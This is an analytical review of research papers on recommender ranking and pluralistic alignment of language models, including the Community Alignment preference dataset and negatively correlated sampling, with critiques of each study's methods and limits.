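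The method assumes that both impulse and usefulness make a person more likely to return, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. The rate of return at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s} \left( a_s \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t - t_s)} + b_s \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t - t_s)} \right)$$

where $\mu$ is the person's basic rate of visiting and the sum covers all earlier sessions $s$, at times $t_s$. The number $a_s$ measures how strongly the session's content appealed to impulse, and $b_s$ measures how useful it was. The program works out both by comparing the content with two embeddings of the user, one for each motive. In most of the experiments $\beta_1$ was 4 and $\beta_2$ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect had lost 98% of its strength and the useful effect 63%.

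Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the pattern of visits determines both embeddings, and that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. In simulations, ranking items by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking them by engagement achieved about half as much when the two motives conflicted even slightly.

The simulated users followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these results don't show that the method would work on a real platform. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the program couldn't separate them. One experiment used about a million sessions for a single user, or 280 years at ten sessions a day, although the paper suggests pooling similar users. The proof requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real recommender systems constantly adapt to past behaviour.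 The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If someone returns for years out of compulsion, the method could count those visits as evidence of usefulness. Nickel's later point about circularity applies here, because data on visits alone can't confirm the assumption used to interpret those visits.

### Ranking comments so that groups are represented

A platform that knows what each person approves of still has to decide whose preferences to satisfy. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) covers the case of a site that can highlight only a few comments below an article. If the site picks the comments that score highest for popularity or civility, it may leave out a large group entirely.

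The paper uses justified representation, a rule from the theory of elections. Suppose $n$ users read the comments on a site and the site highlights $k$ comments. For every group of at least $n/k$ users who all approve of some comment in common, the rule requires that at least one member approve of at least one highlighted comment. The site needs no information about anyone's race, religion or politics, because the groups are defined by which comments users approve of.

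Adding this rule can lower the total score of the highlighted comments. Revel and colleagues measure this loss as a ratio, the best possible score without the rule divided by the best score with it. In the worst case, if the site highlights ten comments and scores them by how well they do across opposing groups, the rule can cut the total to a tenth. But if the users fall into $g$ groups, each with some comment that all its members approve of, the ratio is at most $k/(k-g)$, where $k$ is the number of highlighted comments. With ten comments and two groups, that is 1.25.

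Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service where people answer questions and vote on each other's answers. The two sessions had about 300 participants each and covered ten questions in total. For each question, a program chose comments until the set satisfied the rule, then filled the remaining places, up to eight, with the highest-scoring comments. The table shows the share of participants who approved of none of the eight.

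| How comments were scored | Unrepresented without the rule | Unrepresented with the rule | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating qualities such as reasoning and respect | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The loss was small because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the rule, which also shows how little the rule requires. Suppose 60 people approve of one set of ten comments and 40 people approve of a different set. A site with ten places could give nine to the majority and one to the minority and still comply. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a group that agrees on enough ideas gets a share of the top places close to its share of the participants. The 40 people would then get about four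 of the ten places, and about two of the first five.

The Remesh results also depend partly on estimates, because each participant voted on only a few comments and Remesh's software estimated the other approvals. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that people are truly represented only if such estimates are accurate. The researchers also re-ranked old comments instead of testing the method on a live site, so the experiment couldn't show how the new ranking would change what people write or approve of.

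## Community Alignment: learning preferences on which people differ

Preference datasets have their own sampling problem, because people can only choose among the responses they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four responses are secular, researchers can't tell from the choices that anyone wanted a religious one, however many people take part.

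This is the starting point of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which was part of the 2026 programme of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Lily Hong Zhang and Smitha Milli are its joint first authors. Milli works on pluralistic alignment in FAIR's AI & Society group, according to her Foresight Institute profile.

### Comparing people with models

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team prepared 60 everyday requests, such as asking for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of them and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One response was the default output of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The team chose the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them.

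For 70% of the requests, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones, which emphasize reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For example, career advice might be to seek a steady income or to seek work the person loves.

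A choice counted as 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a scale was the average of these numbers. Scores varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. The original survey covers topics such as God and abortion, and the team suspects that national differences show less in everyday requests.

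The team then had 21 language models answer the same requests in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. The team calls this sameness an algorithmic monoculture. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

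### What the 41% figure measures

According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. The team took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure doesn't mean that people liked 41% of the answers. This method can overstate the match, since a single unusual model can lower the threshold for all 21.

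Other features of the calculation exaggerate the gap. The judge had to pick the more secular or more self-expressive of two responses, and it rarely recorded a tie. A model whose answers were all slightly more secular than the balanced response would therefore score close to 1, while a person who always chose the balanced response would score 0.5.

Chance also affects people's scores much more than models'. Each participant saw about seven requests for each scale. The main analysis drops every choice of the default response, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so a typical American's score is based on about three choices. If people picked at random among the other three responses, 37% would still fall on the secular side and 37% on the traditional side after three choices. About 40% would score 0.5 or more on both scales. The models' scores vary less because they are averages over all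 the relevant requests. Some of the contrast between scattered people and clustered models therefore comes from averaging, and the 41% figure can't by itself show that individuals have stable, differing values.

The team had good reason to drop the default response. It was usually secular or self-expressive, so including it would have given people two options on one side and one on the other. But the default was popular. With four options, random choice would have selected it 25% of the time, yet Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. For these requests, a company could have given every American the default response and matched their first choice more than half the time. People may have liked its wording more than its values. When the team included these choices, scores moved towards self-expression, though a substantial group in every country stayed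 on the survival side.

### Negatively correlated sampling

The evidence about what models leave out is stronger, because it doesn't depend on scores for individual people. Developers usually create a set of candidate responses by temperature sampling, in which a model answers the same request several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Across models, a set of four such answers included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which increases this randomness, didn't reliably make the values expressed in the answers more varied.

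A simple calculation shows why drawing more answers is a poor solution. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, independently of the others, then four answers include a traditional one with probability

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$$

Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, far too many for a person to compare carefully.

In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to be included. The team did this by instructing one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". Although the instruction didn't name any particular values, the share of candidate sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%. The models could already express these values but rarely did so by default. The paper compares the method to rules for electing committees,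 including the one Revel and colleagues used to choose comments.

### Training on the more varied responses

The next experiment tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. The team took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and prepared three sets of candidate responses. One came from repeatedly sampling a single Llama model, one came from the same model using negatively correlated sampling, and one consisted of PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the response that expressed it best.

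The team then tried to steer two Llama models towards each value with four methods:

- Prompt steering shows the model ten examples of preferred responses.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the preferred responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has it write new responses and rewards the ones the judge favours.

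The measure of success was the win rate, or how often GPT-4o rated the adapted model above the original at expressing the value. A rate of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model after DPO.

| Target value | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
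| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The paper summarizes the fine-tuning results as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. This describes most runs fairly, but the full range was 43–68% before fine-tuning and 55–96% after, and 7 of the 24 runs with negatively correlated responses stayed below 70%, five of them for secular-rational values. A model that already gives secular answers has little room to become more secular, but that doesn't explain why self-expression, another default value, improved so much. Prompt steering was less reliable. For the smaller model and survival values, it did worse with the new responses (43%) than with PRISM's original ones (49%).

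GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. It agreed with the team's own labels about 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. The team replies that GPT-4o's errors matter little because the experiment only tests whether a model can learn GPT-4o's preferences. This reply works for the negative result, since if a model trained on GPT-4o's choices fails even when GPT-4o is the judge, the candidate responses are a likely cause. It works less well for the positive result, which shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values. That idea may differ from what a religious family in Brazil or India would want. The team also acknowledges that it hasn't shown the same benefit for values outside the two scales.

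### The dataset

For Community Alignment itself, the team collected choices from 3,603 human annotators in the same five countries, in two rounds in April–May and September–October 2025. Each annotator held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four responses at every turn. In the first turn, negatively correlated sampling produced three of the responses, and the fourth was the default. In later turns, it produced all four.

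PRISM is the closest comparison.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of individual choices |

Community Alignment is better suited to studying how people disagree about the same prompt, but PRISM has a wider geographical range and records more about each person. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, described how they wanted an AI system to behave, and rated responses on a scale instead of only picking the best.

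The Community Alignment team hoped its annotators would match each country's users of generative AI, but this proved difficult. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The team therefore also released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. It couldn't balance education, partly because everyone had to know some English to follow the instructions and explain their choices. This requirement also excluded people who speak no English from the multilingual dataset.

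The shared prompts also omit some of the subjects on which people disagree most. The team excluded politics, physical and mental health, and human rights when it had a model write them. This limits the dataset because the shared prompts are the best source for comparing many people's answers to one question. Annotators could still raise the excluded subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss their values.

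### Testing for individual preferences

The large number of choices per person was meant to help researchers adapt models to individuals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this with 200 English-language users, who had a median of 225 preference pairs each. Their model gives a response $y$ to prompt $x$ the following score for user $u$:

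$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding of the prompt and response, and $V$ contains a few directions along which responses can differ. The weights $\bar{w}$ describe what users like in general, and $\delta_u$ describes how user $u$ differs from that. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much these individual differences contribute.

An existing scoring model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and adding the shared preferences raised this to 67%. Removing the individual terms, however, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, adjusting the model after five choices made predictions slightly worse. The result on PRISM was similar.

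The method can find individual preferences when they are strong and take the form it models. On artificial data in which users had opposing preferences, it predicted 91% of choices from a user's own preferences but 52% from shared ones. Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently. The embeddings came from a model built to predict general preferences, so they may omit some of the features on which people differ.

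People could also disagree without having consistent individual tastes. Someone might want a religious reply to a question about a death but a secular reply to one about a career. In that case, showing users a range of answers would be more promising than building a profile of each user. The prompts with many annotators would also be the most useful part of the dataset.

The 21 models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) examines newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by asking them 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. This is a different test, because a model's survey answers often don't match the values in its ordinary replies.

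### When similar answers are a fault

Nickel also co-authored *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025, revised April 2026), which argues that sameness in a model's outputs is a fault only for some tasks. Jokes should vary, but a model should always name the same country as the largest Spanish-speaking one. For a mathematics problem, the answer should stay the same, but the method may vary.

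The paper sorts requests into eight types and defines a meaningful difference for each. The model first identifies the type of request, then receives a matching instruction, such as one to vary the plot and tone of a story. This corrects a weakness in the Community Alignment prompt. On questions with one right answer, general requests for variety produced about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. With the new method, the three commercial models tested consistently gave one answer. On creative and advice questions, the method produced more variety than the general prompt.

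Jain and colleagues also report that increasing variety reduces quality only slightly when both are measured according to the task. This evidence is partly circular, because the AI judges measured variety with the same definitions the models had been prompted to follow. In a study of 22 people, those who hadn't seen the definitions mostly agreed with those who had, which suggests that the definitions are sensible. But the method depends on the model recognizing the task, which the smaller open models did only about half the time.

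### Objections to pluralistic alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* calls learning diverse preferences an intermediate step. Developers who can learn a preference still have to decide whether to act on it. The paper doesn't recommend steering models to every preference, and it acknowledges that personalization may need limits.

In *Position*, a paper for the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at the ICML conference, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that those limits should come first. They want developers to train AI systems to be competent within fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to apply pluralism only where those requirements are met. They point out that fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. An AI system that adapted to such views could help people take part in corruption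 and make it harder to end.

This position conflicts only partly with Community Alignment. Kazeev and Phan accept that models should adapt to differences such as individualism versus collectivism, and most requests for travel tips or career advice fall well above their floor. Their more serious objection is to human approval as a training signal. People often reward answers that flatter them or confirm what they already believe. Annotators for Community Alignment were asked to rely only on their own opinions, and offering them more varied responses doesn't stop them from preferring a pleasing falsehood. Developers would need other evidence, such as tests of factual accuracy, to correct for this.

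The proposed floor also fails to cover one of the paper's main examples of a harmful majority view, support for hitting children. Hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, so a model could be accurate, honest and lawful and still help a parent do it. Kazeev and Phan could reply that competent advice takes account of the harm to the child. But that requires deciding which outcomes matter, and they treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate disagreement. To rule out their own example, they need a further value, such as protecting children from violence.

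Another concern is that including more people's views could make models less safe. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The choice of raters also affected the models' measured safety, as models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic output than models trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points.

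The paper concludes that inclusive methods improve safety, although its full title refers to trade-offs between safety and inclusivity. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Training only on unanimous ratings worked worst. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the benefit seems to come from counting minority ratings. A developer could get most of that benefit without modelling each group separately. The clearest trade-off was between reducing toxicity and increasing emotional awareness. Models trained for both improved less on toxicity than models trained on toxicity alone.

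These results depend on GPT-4o-mini, which scored the toxicity of the trained models' output. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if men and women disagree about what is toxic, a single scorer's ratings will fit some people's standard better than others', and the experiment can't show which standard is right.
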